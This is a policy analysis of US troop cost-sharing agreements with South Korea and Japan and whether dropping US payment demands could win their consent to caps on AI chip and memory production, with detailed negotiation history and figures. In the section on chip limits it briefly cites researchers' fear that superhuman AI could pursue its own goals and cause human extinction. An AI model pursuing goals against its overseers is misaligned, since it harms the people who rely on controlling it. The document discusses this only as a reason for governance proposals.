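# Host-Nation Cost-Sharing in South Korea and Japan as a Concession for Limits on Chip Output

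## What host-nation cost-sharing is, and what a limit on chip output would ask

South Korea hosts about 28,500 US troops and Japan about 55,000. Both governments contribute money or in-kind support towards keeping them there, which is known as host-nation support. These contributions run to a few billion dollars a year. They are small compared with either country's budget, but the governments have to renegotiate them every few years, and since 2019 Washington has repeatedly asked for several times what it was getting.

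South Korean companies also make most of the specialised memory for advanced AI chips, and Japanese companies make much of the machinery and many of the materials used to produce them. Some researchers want governments to cap the output of these chips so that AI develops more slowly or under closer control. A cap would need the consent of the countries that make the parts, and governments usually want something in return for consent. The question is whether the United States could win it by dropping its demands that South Korea and Japan pay more towards the cost of US troops stationed there.

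The U.S. alliance with South Korea grew out of the Korean War (1950–1953). A mutual defence treaty in force since 1954 allows the United States to station land, air and sea forces in the country, chiefly to help defend it against North Korea. Japan has been a treaty ally since 1952, and its treaty gives the United States the right to base forces there in return for a security guarantee. About 70 percent of the facilities and areas those forces use are in Okinawa, an island chain with less than 1 percent of Japan's land, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Japan Relations* (2026).

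Washington benefits too. In *Burden Sharing* (2021), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, US embassy officials in Tokyo and Seoul said that the troops let the United States project power across the region and deter China, Russia and North Korea. Nine outside experts largely agreed that the presence benefits US security. Because both sides gain, no obvious principle determines how much each should pay, so they bargain over the split.

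### Who pays by default

Each alliance has a status of forces agreement (SOFA), a treaty on the legal position of US forces in the host country. The two SOFAs start from nearly the same rule. The South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* summarises Article V of the Korean SOFA as requiring the United States to pay all the costs of maintaining its forces and South Korea to provide land and facilities free of charge. Article XXIV of Japan's SOFA also requires the United States to pay for the upkeep of its forces, except for land rent and compensation to local communities, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Japan's payment for US military-related expenses exceeds 1 trillion yen* (2026), which draws on the Japanese Communist Party's daily, Akahata.

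Washington and its hosts therefore argue almost entirely about exceptions to a treaty rule. In 1978 Japan began paying more than the SOFA required, as voluntary support that the Japanese press calls the "sympathy budget". South Korea began doing so in 1991. The legal instrument for these exceptions is the Special Measures Agreement (SMA), which commits the host for a fixed term to specified costs that the United States would otherwise pay.

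South Korea's SMA sets a total, while Japan's does not. Seoul and Washington agree on an amount for the year and then divide it among labour, logistics and construction, according to the *2020 Defence White Paper* from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense. The current Korean agreement sets about $1.19 billion for 2026. In the *Agreement Between Japan and the United States of America* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), signed in January 2022, Japan promises to bear "all or a part" of certain costs, decides the actual amount each fiscal year, and notifies Washington. Washington therefore tends to demand a total from Seoul, but with Tokyo it has to negotiate over the list of covered costs or ask for something outside it.

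SMAs also expire, Japan's on 31 March 2027 and South Korea's on 31 December 2030. Without a successor, the SOFA rule applies again and Washington pays the bill. On paper this favours the host. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Special Measures Agreements (SMAs)* (2025) notes that the Korean agreement has no withdrawal clause and that the parties can change it only by written agreement. It adds that an administration might still use troop withdrawals or tariffs on Korean goods as pressure to reopen the agreement. Washington's bargaining power over troop costs comes from outside the cost-sharing agreements, so in practice cost-sharing already involves trade.

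### What the money buys

GAO's figures for 2016–2019 remain the standard public account. In *The True Cost of the U.S. Military in South Korea*, the Center for International Policy, a Washington think tank, counts them among the best available data but warns that the Pentagon's record-keeping makes a complete calculation impossible.

| 2016–2019 totals, billions of US dollars (GAO) | Japan | South Korea |
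|---|---|---|
| US obligations for its permanent presence | 20.9 | 13.4 |
| Host's direct support, cash and in kind | 12.6 | 5.8 |
| Under SMAs: local labour | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Under SMAs: utilities | 0.8 | none |
| Under SMAs: logistics | none | 0.5 |
| Under SMAs: construction | none | 1.4 |
| Under SMAs: moving training exercises | 0.2 | none |
| Outside SMAs: relocating US forces and bases | 5.6 | 2.5 |
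| Outside SMAs: other labour costs and facilities | 1.6 | none |

Together, the US and host figures come to about $8.4 billion a year in Japan and $4.8 billion in South Korea. Japan paid roughly 38 percent of its total and South Korea roughly 30 percent. Much of the host share went on moving bases, often at the host's request. The SMA payments alone averaged about $1.3 billion a year for Japan and $0.8 billion for South Korea. GAO left out the cost of units that rotate through on temporary tours. It also left out indirect support such as forgone rent and waived taxes, which the Pentagon does not track and which one US official thought should not count towards burden-sharing. A host that counts indirect support arrives at a much larger contribution than Washington does.

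Labour is the largest SMA item in Japan and one of the two largest in South Korea. Japan directly pays Japanese nationals who work on US bases, up to a ceiling of 23,178 employees in 2020, when the United States was paying for about 3,000 more. South Korea provides cash for the wages and benefits of Korean staff. Its logistics money goes to Korean firms that store ammunition, distribute fuel and maintain facilities, and Korean builders do the construction. Japan's current agreement also covers equipment for training ranges and the electricity, gas, water, sewerage and heating fuel that US forces buy in Japan.

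Most of this money stays in the host country. GAO gives no overall share, but its categories allow a rough estimate. Wages, utilities, facilities, the work in Okinawa and the two largest base-construction projects account for about $10.7 billion of Japan's $12.6 billion, or 85 percent. The clearest outflow is $1 billion in cash towards moving Marines to Guam. Almost all of South Korea's $5.8 billion went on local wages, local contractors and buildings in the country. The main exception is a small cash payment for design and oversight of construction.

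Host-nation support costs the host's treasury much more than it costs the host's economy. That may not hold for the larger sums Washington has asked for. Of the $20.9 billion that the United States committed in Japan, $11.5 billion was for its own military personnel. The rest came to about $2.3 billion a year. Tripling Japan's SMA payments at the levels of those years would have added about $2.6 billion a year, enough to cover all the non-personnel costs and a small part of the personnel costs. Such payments are simply a transfer abroad, so an ally has more reason to give something up to avoid them.

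### Three demands that go by one name

Officials and journalists use "burden-sharing" for at least three different things.

Host-nation support, the narrowest of them, is money or services that reduce the US bill for troops in the host country. Even this definition is loose. Japan Press Weekly puts Japan's spending related to US forces in fiscal 2025 at 1.2 trillion yen, but that figure includes base realignment and Okinawa projects as well as the sympathy budget, and more than a quarter of it came from a supplementary budget.

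National defence spending is what an ally spends on its own armed forces. In 2022 Japan planned to raise this spending to 2 percent of GDP by fiscal 2027, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has since brought the date forward by two years. Washington wants allies to spend more because a stronger ally takes on more of the fighting. The ally keeps the forces it has paid for, and the spending does not directly lower the Pentagon's costs in Okinawa.

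The remaining demand is for purchases and investment. Japan is buying Tomahawk missiles for an estimated $2.35 billion. In a July 2025 trade agreement, it also promised to buy more US defense equipment, aircraft, energy and farm goods, and to fund $550 billion of investment in strategic US sectors, including semiconductors and AI. In return, the United States set a tariff of 15 percent instead of the 25 percent it had first proposed. The Congressional Research Service lists all this under trade, though arms purchases also come up in arguments about burden-sharing.

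The difference matters for any exchange because the US could ease one of the three demands and keep the others. If Washington gave up a claim for higher host-nation support and then asked for the same money in missile orders, the ally would gain little. From here on, "relief" means only a US decision to drop, reduce or postpone a demand for host-nation support. The investment pledges are hundreds of times larger than an annual SMA payment, and a concession on them would be a separate bargain.

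### What a limit on chip output is

A chip output limit is an agreed ceiling on the production of AI chips, or of something they need. The case for one rests on how companies build AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, trace progress to large numbers of specialised chips and better algorithms. Chips are much easier to count, because they are expensive, frontier developers need thousands of them, and a handful of factories make them. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before its developers train it, so a limit has to use computing power as a proxy for danger.

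People want such a limit for different reasons. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, mainly fear that AI far more capable than people would pursue its own goals and cause human extinction. They add that a halt would help against mass unemployment, misuse and war between states. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes a milder case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Much of the public is uneasy too. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October in which 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast.

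The effect of a limit on chip output depends on how fast output is growing. In an estimate published in its *Data Insights* on 29 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Growth in 2023 was about sixfold. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and it thinks they may reflect a lull between chip generations. If sales would otherwise have kept growing at the current rate, a freeze at today's quarterly output would leave them at 40 percent of their expected level after one year and 16 percent after two. The world's total stock of chips would still grow, since each quarter's output would add to it.

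The ceiling's unit also matters. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of TPUs, the AI processors that Broadcom supplies to Google, rose about 65 percent by number, while their combined computing power doubled. A ceiling on the number of chips would have missed much of the increase in computing power. Even a ceiling on computing power would not fully limit the capacity to run AI agents, which by Epoch's count grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

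A limit on chip output could apply to any of several parts. An AI chip combines a processor, called the logic die, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that supply it with data. A demanding step called advanced packaging joins the two. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* treats logic, HBM and packaging as the parts whose supply can constrain output. A finished chip needs all three, so limiting the scarcest one limits total chip output.

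South Korea and Japan do not control all of these. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, and dominates advanced packaging. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. But two or three companies dominate HBM, and the largest, SK hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. The other is the American firm Micron. Japan's strength is earlier in the supply chain, in machines that coat, clean and test wafers, and in the wafers and light-sensitive chemicals.

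Washington would therefore ask Seoul to limit HBM, which would cut the supply of finished chips within months, and Tokyo to limit equipment and materials. A limit on materials could also act quickly, but one on equipment would act slowly because existing factories would keep using the machines they have. Its effect would also last longer. Scher and colleagues propose stricter rules for machinery than for chips because AI chips are typically in use for only a few years, whereas a factory can produce them for many.

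### The proposals as they stand in late 2026

MIRI's November 2025 draft is the most detailed proposal. It would have a coalition led by the US and China ban the largest AI training runs, those above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Owners of more than 16 top-end chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep them in declared facilities open to inspection. Under Article VI, which covers production, inspectors would track every new AI chip from the manufacture of its memory and logic through packaging and assembly to installation, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would need the consensus of the governing council to transfer chipmaking equipment to one another.

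The output limit is in the article's last paragraph and is optional. The council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips", at a level that allows for replacing old chips and for modest growth in approved uses. The limit is meant to stop a member from building up spare capacity, then leaving the agreement and racing ahead. Scher and colleagues otherwise want production to continue, because they think chips under supervision do a great deal of good. They would consider a complete ban on new AI chips only if monitoring proved impossible. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist and that the agreement would mean giving up the US lead in AI. To bring in reluctant countries, they mention sanctions and also benefits "such as security and access to AI infrastructure", which is the closest the draft comes to exchanging military protection for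 restraint on chips.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections to hold a factory to a maximum number of chips, controls on machines and materials such as silicon wafers, and shutdowns that outsiders could confirm from satellite images and electricity use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) bases its plan on tracking every new chip, with a halt at any factory that inspectors cannot track and, in the worst case, a halt to all new production. It does not treat secret factories as a serious worry today, because a plant able to make frontier chips is too large and complex to build covertly. Secret factories would become feasible if the rules had to cover weaker chips. In that case, tracking the manufacturing equipment would also help, and Japan's cooperation would matter more than it does now.

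All of these designs need a willing government, and the present US administration has said it does not want a slowdown. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reports that President Trump rejected the idea in September, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. Amodei himself conceded that a verifiable US-Chinese limit may be out of reach. The next month Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, suggested breaking the impasse by having Washington threaten to throttle trade to bring Beijing into a mutual agreement on the pace of AI. This proposal also links trade to AI, but it threatens a rival, whereas a bargain with Seoul or Tokyo would offer relief to an ally.

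A limit on chip output would also affect American buyers first. Nvidia, a US company, designs the vast majority of AI chips, and they use Korean memory. A limit that bound South Korea and Japan but not China would restrict supply to US firms while China's chip industry, still small, kept growing. An administration whose stated aim is to stay ahead would probably count that as a loss, unless the limit were part of a wider agreement that included China or applied only to sales Washington already wanted to stop.

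### When one concession can pay for another

Issue linkage means negotiating two separate matters together so that a concession on one can be traded for a concession on the other. The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett explained why this can work in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979). When one country gets most of the gains from an agreement, the other has little reason to sign it. If a second issue mainly benefits the other country, settling both together can leave each better off without the awkwardness of an open cash payment. James Sebenius, a scholar of negotiation, warned in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that adding an issue can make an agreement possible but can also prevent one that was within reach, for instance by drawing in people who stand to lose.

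Troop costs and chips have roughly the right shape. Taken alone, a dispute over host-nation support is close to zero-sum, since a dollar more from Seoul is a dollar less for Washington to find. A chip limit alone asks South Korea or Japan to give up sales for a benefit that the whole world shares. Joined together, they make a workable bargain if two things hold:

- the ally values relief more than the limit costs it (*R* > *C*);
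- Washington values the limit more than the money it forgoes (*V* > *M*).

The value of relief, *R*, is usually less than the sum in the headlines. An ally that expects to talk a demand down, or to outlast the president who made it, will concede little to have it withdrawn. Suppose, for illustration, that Washington asks for an extra $3 billion a year and the ally sees a one-in-three chance of having to pay. Relief is then worth about $1 billion a year to the ally, which should refuse any limit that would cost it more. The same discount applies to *M*, because Washington gives up only the money it would have collected.

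If both sides judge those odds alike, and all the money would have gone abroad, *R* equals *M*. The two conditions then become *C* < *R* = *M* < *V*, so a bargain is possible only if the limit is worth more to Washington than it costs the ally. Relief is only the means of paying the ally, so if *V* is negative, as the president's remarks in September imply for a general slowdown, no amount of forgone troop money makes a bargain possible.

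Real cases will differ from this. An ally may value certainty, or not being threatened with troop withdrawals, which raises *R* above the expected payment. If the extra money would have been spent on local wages and builders, *R* falls below *M*, because the ally would have kept most of the benefit of its spending. Sebenius's caution also applies within the ally, where taxpayers get the relief but chip companies and their workers bear the cost of the limit and can be expected to fight it.

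The hypothesis is that a US offer to drop its demands for higher host-nation support could lead South Korea or Japan to accept a limit on chip output that it would otherwise refuse. It fails if the relief is worth less to the ally than the lost output, or if the US would rather have the money or the chips than the limit.

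## South Korea, 2019 to 2021: the demand for five billion dollars

In 2019 President Trump asked South Korea to pay about $5 billion a year towards the US forces it hosts, roughly five times what it was paying. In 2021 President Biden settled for about $1 billion. The gap between those figures is a first estimate of what a promise to drop such a demand is worth.

The dispute grew out of a smaller one. South Korea paid about $830 million in 2018, the last year of a five-year agreement. In talks on the next agreement, the tenth SMA, Trump wanted Seoul to double its payment and cover all costs except those of the American personnel themselves, according to *What the Return of Trump Would Mean for South Korea* (Work, 2024). Around the end of 2018, Washington lowered its demand to $1 billion, in what UPI called a final offer, on condition that the two sides renegotiate after a year. In February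 2019 they signed for 1.0389 trillion won, which Truthdig's *South Korea, U.S. Sign Cost-Sharing Deal for American Troops* converts to $924 million. This was an increase of 8.2 percent, compared with the 100 percent Trump had first wanted.

The one-year term was Seoul's larger concession. Earlier agreements had usually lasted five years, but after this one Seoul was negotiating again by September.

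### Where the figure came from

John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser until September 2019, described in a memoir how the demand began. After Bolton visited Tokyo and Seoul in July 2019, Trump told him that the way to get $8 billion a year from Japan and $5 billion from South Korea was to threaten to withdraw all US forces. The Korea Times' *Trump threatened to pull troops if S. Korea didn't give $5 bln* (2020) quotes Trump's reaction to news of North Korean missile launches: "This is a good time to be asking for the money."

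Bolton also wrote that Trump thought allies should pay "cost plus 50 percent", as Majalla's *The Unravelling of the U.S.-South Korean Alliance* recounts. That formula does not produce $5 billion. Work puts the direct costs of basing the troops at about $3 billion, which would make the bill $4.5 billion. Snyder, in *U.S.-South Korea Tensions*, reckoned that Seoul already covered 40 to 45 percent of non-personnel costs. On that basis the full cost was $2.1 billion to $2.3 billion, and half as much again comes to no more than $3.5 billion. Charging for the troops' salaries, training and equipment as well would overshoot, at more than $10 billion a year by the estimate of O'Hanlon, in *What is going on with the United States alliance with South Korea?*

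Congressional aides gave a simpler explanation in *Trump hikes price tag for US forces in Korea almost 400%*, a CNN report carried by KVIA. They said the president named a number, officials talked him down to $4.7 billion, and the State and Defense Departments then looked for costs that would add up to it. One aide called it "a backwards process". The officials added a heading called "readiness", which could cover joint exercises, units that rotate through the country and bombers flown in as a show of force. They also considered charging for US personnel stationed there. The Korea Times (2019) also listed support for the troops' families.

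These categories were harder for Seoul to accept than a larger sum would have been. Existing SMA payments stayed almost entirely inside South Korea, but the new categories would have required Seoul to help pay for US military operations, some of them far from Korea. O'Hanlon thought the existing categories were the right standard and saw room for perhaps a couple of hundred million dollars more a year.

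### Walkout, lapse and furlough

Talks broke down in Seoul on 19 November 2019. Stars and Stripes reported that the US negotiator, James DeHart, left on the second day, saying the Korean proposals did not meet the US request for "fair and equitable burden sharing". According to a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2020), the Korean side had offended the Americans by proposing to cut its payment. A South Korean official denied this.

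A month later DeHart told reporters that $5 billion was no longer the number under discussion. He still wanted Seoul to share the cost of transporting, equipping and training American troops. His counterpart, Jeong Eun-bo, would not pay for forces outside South Korea and insisted on keeping the existing framework (Yi, 2019, *Media war intensifies over SMA negotiations*). The tenth SMA expired on 31 December with nothing to replace it.

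Washington therefore paid, and in June 2020 the Department of Defense complained that it had "unilaterally shouldered the burden for all costs" since the expiry. At talks in Los Angeles that March, South Korea had offered an increase of at least 13 percent. Lim, in *US-ROK Defense Cost-Sharing 'Provisional Agreement' Officially Rejected by Trump*, describes a tentative working-level deal at 13 percent for five years. Trump rejected it at the start of April, and did so publicly later that month. In May a senior US official named a new "final offer" of $1.3 billion, about 1.59 trillion won, according to Baek in *US, "South Korea Must Pay $1.3 Billion in Defense Cost Sharing"*. That was about 50 percent more than the 2019 payment.

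The lapse did hurt South Korea in one way. On 1 April 2020 US Forces Korea (USFK) put about 4,000 of its Korean employees on unpaid leave, saying that it needed Seoul's contribution to help pay them. Abraham Denmark, a former US defence official, told Reuters that this had never happened before in the alliance. The command kept the staff it needed for safety and minimum readiness. The pandemic had already made the bases quieter, and it also prevented the furloughed workers from gathering in protest, so their union sent one demonstrator at a time.

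In February South Korea's defence minister asked Washington to settle the workers' wages separately from the wider dispute, but the Americans refused because they wanted a comprehensive agreement. The National Assembly passed a law in late April to support the workers directly. On 2 June the Pentagon agreed to let South Korea pay more than $200 million to cover the whole Korean workforce until the end of the year. Yang and Lim, in *US Accepts South Korea's Burden for USFK Worker Wages*, attribute the change to the joint exercises due in August, which would have been difficult to run without Korean staff. Washington had given up its most effective means of pressure after two months, without getting an increase.

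### The agreement of March 2021

Biden took office in January 2021, and the two governments reached a deal at talks in Washington from 5 to 7 March. Yoo's *South Korea and the U.S. Reach Final Agreement on Defense Cost-Sharing Pact* sets out the terms of the eleventh SMA, which covered the six years from 2020 to 2025. It held the 2020 payment at the 2019 level and raised the 2021 payment by 13.9 percent, to 1.1833 trillion won. From 2022 the payment would rise each year by the previous year's percentage increase in South Korea's defence budget.

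South Korea had already spent 314.4 billion won on payments to the furloughed workers and advance funding of their wages. The agreement subtracted this amount from the 2020 total, leaving 724.5 billion won to pay to the US side.

Of the increase for 2021, 7.4 percentage points matched the growth of the defence budget in 2020. The other 6.5 points, nearly half of the increase, came from raising the minimum share of the money that USFK must spend on wages for Korean staff.

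Some Koreans still thought the terms were poor. The Kyunghyang Shinmun called the agreement far from a reasonable and fair sharing of costs. *Korea to pay 13.9% more to host US troops* (Kang, 2021) reports that others feared the link to the defence budget would push payments up sharply. Under that link, when South Korea spends more on its own forces, as Washington wants, it automatically owes more for American ones.

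### How much of the demand Seoul met

One way to judge such a negotiation is to divide the increase an ally concedes by the increase it was asked for. The February 2019 figures of 1.0389 trillion won and $924 million imply an exchange rate of about 1,124 won to the dollar. At that rate:

- Seoul conceded 0.1444 trillion won in 2021, or $128 million;
- Washington had asked for $5 billion in place of $924 million, an increase of $4,076 million;
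- the first divided by the second is about 3 percent.

The exchange rate hardly affects the result, which is still roughly 3 percent at the weaker rate of about 1,223 won to the dollar implied by the May 2020 offer. Using the reduced demand of $4.7 billion gives 3.4 percent.

The later increases raise the share slightly. The defence budget grew by 5.4 percent in 2021, according to Daily Sabah, and by 3.4 percent in 2022, according to Grevatt and MacDonald in *South Korea finalises USD46.32 billion defence budget for 2022*. Those rates set the increases for 2022 and 2023. For the last two years, the table uses the 6.1 percent annual growth that the defence ministry was planning in August 2020, according to Yang in *2024 Defense Budget Surpasses 60 Trillion Won for the First Time*. That rate is probably too high, since the budget grew by only 3.4 percent in 2022.

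| Year | Payment, trillion won | Increase over 2019, millions of dollars | Share of the demanded increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.039 | 0 | 0% |
| 2021 | 1.183 | 128 | 3.2% |
| 2022 | 1.247 | 185 | 4.5% |
| 2023 | 1.290 | 223 | 5.5% |
| 2024, at planned growth | 1.368 | 293 | 7.2% |
| 2025, at planned growth | 1.452 | 367 | 9.0% |

Over the six years, Seoul would have paid about $1.2 billion more than if its payments had stayed at the 2019 level. The original demand would have cost it about $24 billion extra over the same period, so it agreed to about 5 percent of the increase demanded. That figure overstates the effect of the pressure, because payments would have risen without it. Scott Snyder of the Council on Foreign Relations told CNN that past increases had ranged from 5 to 10 percent. If payments would have risen by that much in 2021 anyway, the demand for $5 billion added roughly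 $35 million to $80 million a year at first.

The ratio is quite different when measured against Washington's last offer of 1.59 trillion won. Seoul would have had to add 0.55 trillion won to meet it, and in 2021 it added about a quarter of that. The United States had already dropped about nine-tenths of the increase it first wanted by the time it made this offer. Noerper (2020) suggests in *Gaps Widen, Tensions Rise* that Seoul may have expected such a reduction from an administration known for high opening demands. An ally with that expectation would have conceded very little in 2019 to have the $5 billion demand withdrawn.

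### Arms, a warship and an intelligence pact

South Korea could also offer more than cash, and how Washington treated those other contributions helps show whether it would accept limits on chip output in place of money.

Arms purchases came up most often. In December 2019 Korean officials told the US side that they had bought about $6.3 billion of American weapons in ten years and spent $6.9 billion on moving US troops to Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul, according to UPI (2019). DeHart called the weapons purchases an "important consideration". By the end of the month the press had reported a deal in which Seoul would buy arms and raise its payment by only 10 to 20 percent, but the State Department rebuffed the reports. In January Jeong denied that the talks had dealt with any particular weapons. According to Lim's *First Defense Cost Negotiation Amid Agreement Gap, No Common Ground Found*, he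 added that Seoul kept mentioning its purchases to get a "fair evaluation" of its contribution. South Korea was asking for credit for past purchases and did not publicly offer new ones in return for a lower bill.

On 21 January 2020 South Korea made a new contribution by extending an anti-piracy mission to the waters around the Strait of Hormuz, where Washington had asked allies to help protect shipping from Iran. It sent a destroyer, a helicopter and 300 troops, costing roughly $28 million a year, according to The Washington Times (2020). The unit stayed outside the US-led coalition. In *Will the Defense Cost-Sharing Payment Decrease with the Dispatch Decision?*, Yang noted hopes in Seoul that the decision would soften the US demand, but the foreign ministry said the mission "flatly has nothing to do" with cost-sharing.

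Similarly, in November Seoul had put off its plan to leave an intelligence-sharing pact with Japan that Washington wanted to preserve. Noerper writes that Seoul was quietly hoping for gentler treatment in the SMA talks.

South Korea received no visible discount for any of this. Washington welcomed the Hormuz mission, but Trump rejected the 13 percent offer about ten weeks later. In May, the senior official who announced the $1.3 billion figure said the South Korean government had done "nothing" while the United States was lowering its demands. The demand did fall steeply over those months, so the gestures may have helped in private. But the 2021 terms that Yoo reports include no allowance for arms or ships. They credit only the workers' pay, which had always been part of the SMA.

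Both governments had reasons to keep the naval deployment separate from the cost-sharing talks. Seoul did not want to appear to be sending sailors to the Gulf to reduce its bill, and Washington could accept a separate deployment and still ask for more. Limits on chip output, if also offered separately, would probably not reduce the bill either. To count as payment, they would need a stated value in the agreement itself.

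### What South Koreans told pollsters

South Korea's National Assembly has to approve each SMA, and it faced an election in April 2020. The public opposed the demand from the start. In January 2019, during the tenth SMA talks, a RealMeter poll found 59 percent against accommodating US demands for a larger contribution and 26 percent in favour (cited in Chicago Council on Global Affairs, *South Korean Public Ready to Call Trump's Bluff*). That November, the state-funded Korea Institute for National Unification found that 96 percent did not want Seoul to pay a larger share (Gallo 2019, *Poll*).

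That figure makes opinion look more rigid than it was. *While Positive toward US Alliance, South Koreans Want to Counter Trump's Demands* reports a telephone poll of 1,000 adults by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a US research organisation. The poll ran from 9 to 11 December 2019, had a margin of error of 3.1 points, and gave respondents choices about how to respond to the $4.7 billion request. Only 26 percent said South Korea should refuse to pay, while 68 percent said it should negotiate a lower cost. Of those who wanted to negotiate, 60 percent wanted the cost kept below 2 trillion won and 30 percent accepted a figure between 2 and 3 trillion. About a fifth of all respondents would therefore have accepted at least 2 trillion won, nearly double the 2019 payment. The new categories were less popular, with 74 percent saying South Korea should not contribute to the costs of US forces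 elsewhere in the Pacific.

The poll also asked what should happen if the talks failed. Fifty-four percent favored keeping the alliance but reducing the number of US troops, and 33 percent favored leaving the number unchanged. Seventy percent thought a failure would be bad for national security. Many South Koreans evidently disliked the idea of fewer American soldiers but preferred it to paying what Trump was asking, which made a threat to withdraw troops less useful.

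The dispute did little harm to South Korean public support for the alliance. The Council surveyed another 1,000 adults between 23 and 25 June 2020, after the furlough. Ninety percent supported the alliance with the United States, against 92 percent in December, a change within the margin of error. Support for "the long-term stationing of US soldiers" was unchanged at 74 percent. Friedhoff (2020), in *Troop Withdrawal Likely to Undermine South Korean Public Support for Alliance*, found that people who had followed the negotiations closely were about as supportive as everyone else. He expected an actual withdrawal to do far more damage than the argument about money.

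### The price of waiting

Seoul offered a 13 percent increase in the spring of 2020 and settled for 13.9 percent a year later, after a new U.S. president had taken office. The extra 0.9 points cost it about $8 million in 2021, but it paid no increase for 2020. If the 13 percent increase had taken effect in 2020 and payments had stayed flat in 2021, South Korea would have paid about $110 million more over the two years than it did.

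The dispute also left some 4,000 people without wages for about two months, halted construction projects, and left the government facing the possibility that Trump would carry out his threat. Work reports that the Pentagon gave the White House options in 2020 for reducing the force. Congress had made this harder by barring cuts below 28,500 troops unless the defence secretary certified that they would not harm US security. Work doubts that this restriction would have stopped a determined president.

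Seoul was also lucky in the 2020 election. If Trump had won, Seoul would have faced at least the $1.3 billion demand, and perhaps the larger one again. The $1.3 billion demand exceeded Seoul's offer by about 0.42 trillion won, or $340 million a year at the exchange rate of the time. A government that gave Trump an even chance of winning, and expected to pay the full $1.3 billion if he did, should have valued relief from the demand at about $170 million a year, roughly 4 percent of the increase originally demanded. Leaving aside the danger to the troops, a limit on chip output would have been a bad exchange for South Korea if it cost more than about $170 million a year.

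The eleventh SMA made it even easier for Seoul to wait. It was the first to allow workers' pay to continue at the previous year's level if an agreement expired without a successor, so Washington would find it harder to use a furlough as pressure again. But waiting could not settle the matter for good. Trump told the journalists Peter Baker and Susan Glasser in 2021 that he regretted not getting the $5 billion and planned to try again in a second term. By early 2024, with that term a real possibility, Seoul was seeking a new agreement with Biden, well over a year before the old one ran out.

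## South Korea, 2024 to 2026: an early agreement and renewed demands

South Korea and the United States signed a new cost-sharing agreement on 4 November 2024, the day before the US presidential election. It sets Seoul's payments until the end of 2030. Donald Trump, who won the election, has kept saying that Seoul should pay several times more, but as of early December 2026 the two governments have not reopened the agreement. Trump has instead put pressure on South Korea through tariffs, investment and military exercises.

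### Signing before the election

The United States and South Korea had settled their previous two agreements late. They signed the tenth SMA more than a month into the only year it covered, and agreed on the eleventh more than a year after the tenth had expired. For the twelfth, they held eight rounds of talks in Washington, Seoul and Hawaii during 2024, Choi reported in Stars and Stripes. They reached a deal at the start of October, almost fifteen months before the eleventh was due to expire.

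South Korea's foreign ministry said the aim was to give US troops stable conditions. Outside observers cited by the Congressional Research Service suspected that both governments wanted to protect the alliance from a change of policy if Trump won. The timetable supports this suspicion. The Korea Times reported on the day of the signing that Seoul was trying to speed up ratification, and the National Assembly approved the agreement on 28 November by 173 votes to 36. It took effect the next day, seven weeks before Trump's inauguration.

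Kurt Campbell, deputy secretary of state in the outgoing US administration, praised South Korea's terms and said he hoped the Trump team would appreciate the deal's "wisdom" (The Korea Times, *Campbell calls defense cost deal with Seoul 'extraordinarily generous'*, 2024).

Seoul paid little for signing early. Its payments had risen by an average of 6.2 percent a year over the previous five years, according to an October 2024 news report carried by KELO, an American broadcaster. The new agreement raised them by 8.3 percent in its first year. The difference is about 29 billion won, or $22 million at the September 2026 rate of roughly 1,360 won to the dollar. The foreign ministry attributed the larger rise to higher maintenance costs and extra Korean staff, so Seoul may have paid even less for the certainty of an early agreement. It might have been willing to pay more, but the Biden administration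 did not ask it to.

### The formula

South Korea pays 1.5192 trillion won in 2026, up from 1.4028 trillion in 2025. The Congressional Research Service converted the 2026 figure to $1.19 billion, but the won had weakened by September 2026, and at that month's exchange rate the figure is closer to $1.1 billion. The 2025 payment was lower than it would have been if it had grown at the rate the defence ministry planned for its budget. By the last year of the eleventh SMA, Seoul was paying about 8 percent of the increase Trump had demanded in 2019.

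From 2027, each year's payment rises by the consumer price inflation rate of two years before, up to a maximum of 5 percent. Inflation in 2025 therefore determines the 2027 increase, and inflation in 2028 determines the last increase, in 2030, so inflation in 2029 or 2030 would not affect the payments.

The eleventh SMA had tied the payment to South Korea's defence budget, which was growing faster than prices. The table compares the new formula with the old one, assuming that the defence budget grows by 7.7 percent a year, the rate used in a projection in Financial News' *South Korea Makes Largest-Ever $25 Billion Purchase of U.S. Advanced Weapons* (2025).

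| Payment, trillion won | At 2% inflation | At the 5% cap | Under the old link to the defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.519 | 1.519 | 1.519 |
| 2027 | 1.550 | 1.595 | 1.636 |
| 2028 | 1.581 | 1.675 | 1.762 |
| 2029 | 1.612 | 1.759 | 1.898 |
| 2030 | 1.644 | 1.847 | 2.044 |
| Five-year total | 7.906 | 8.395 | 8.859 |

At 2 percent inflation, South Korea would pay about 0.95 trillion won (roughly $700 million) less over the five years than under the old link. It would pay less even at the cap. At 2 percent inflation, its annual payment would not exceed the 1.59 trillion won that Washington asked for in May 2020 until 2029.

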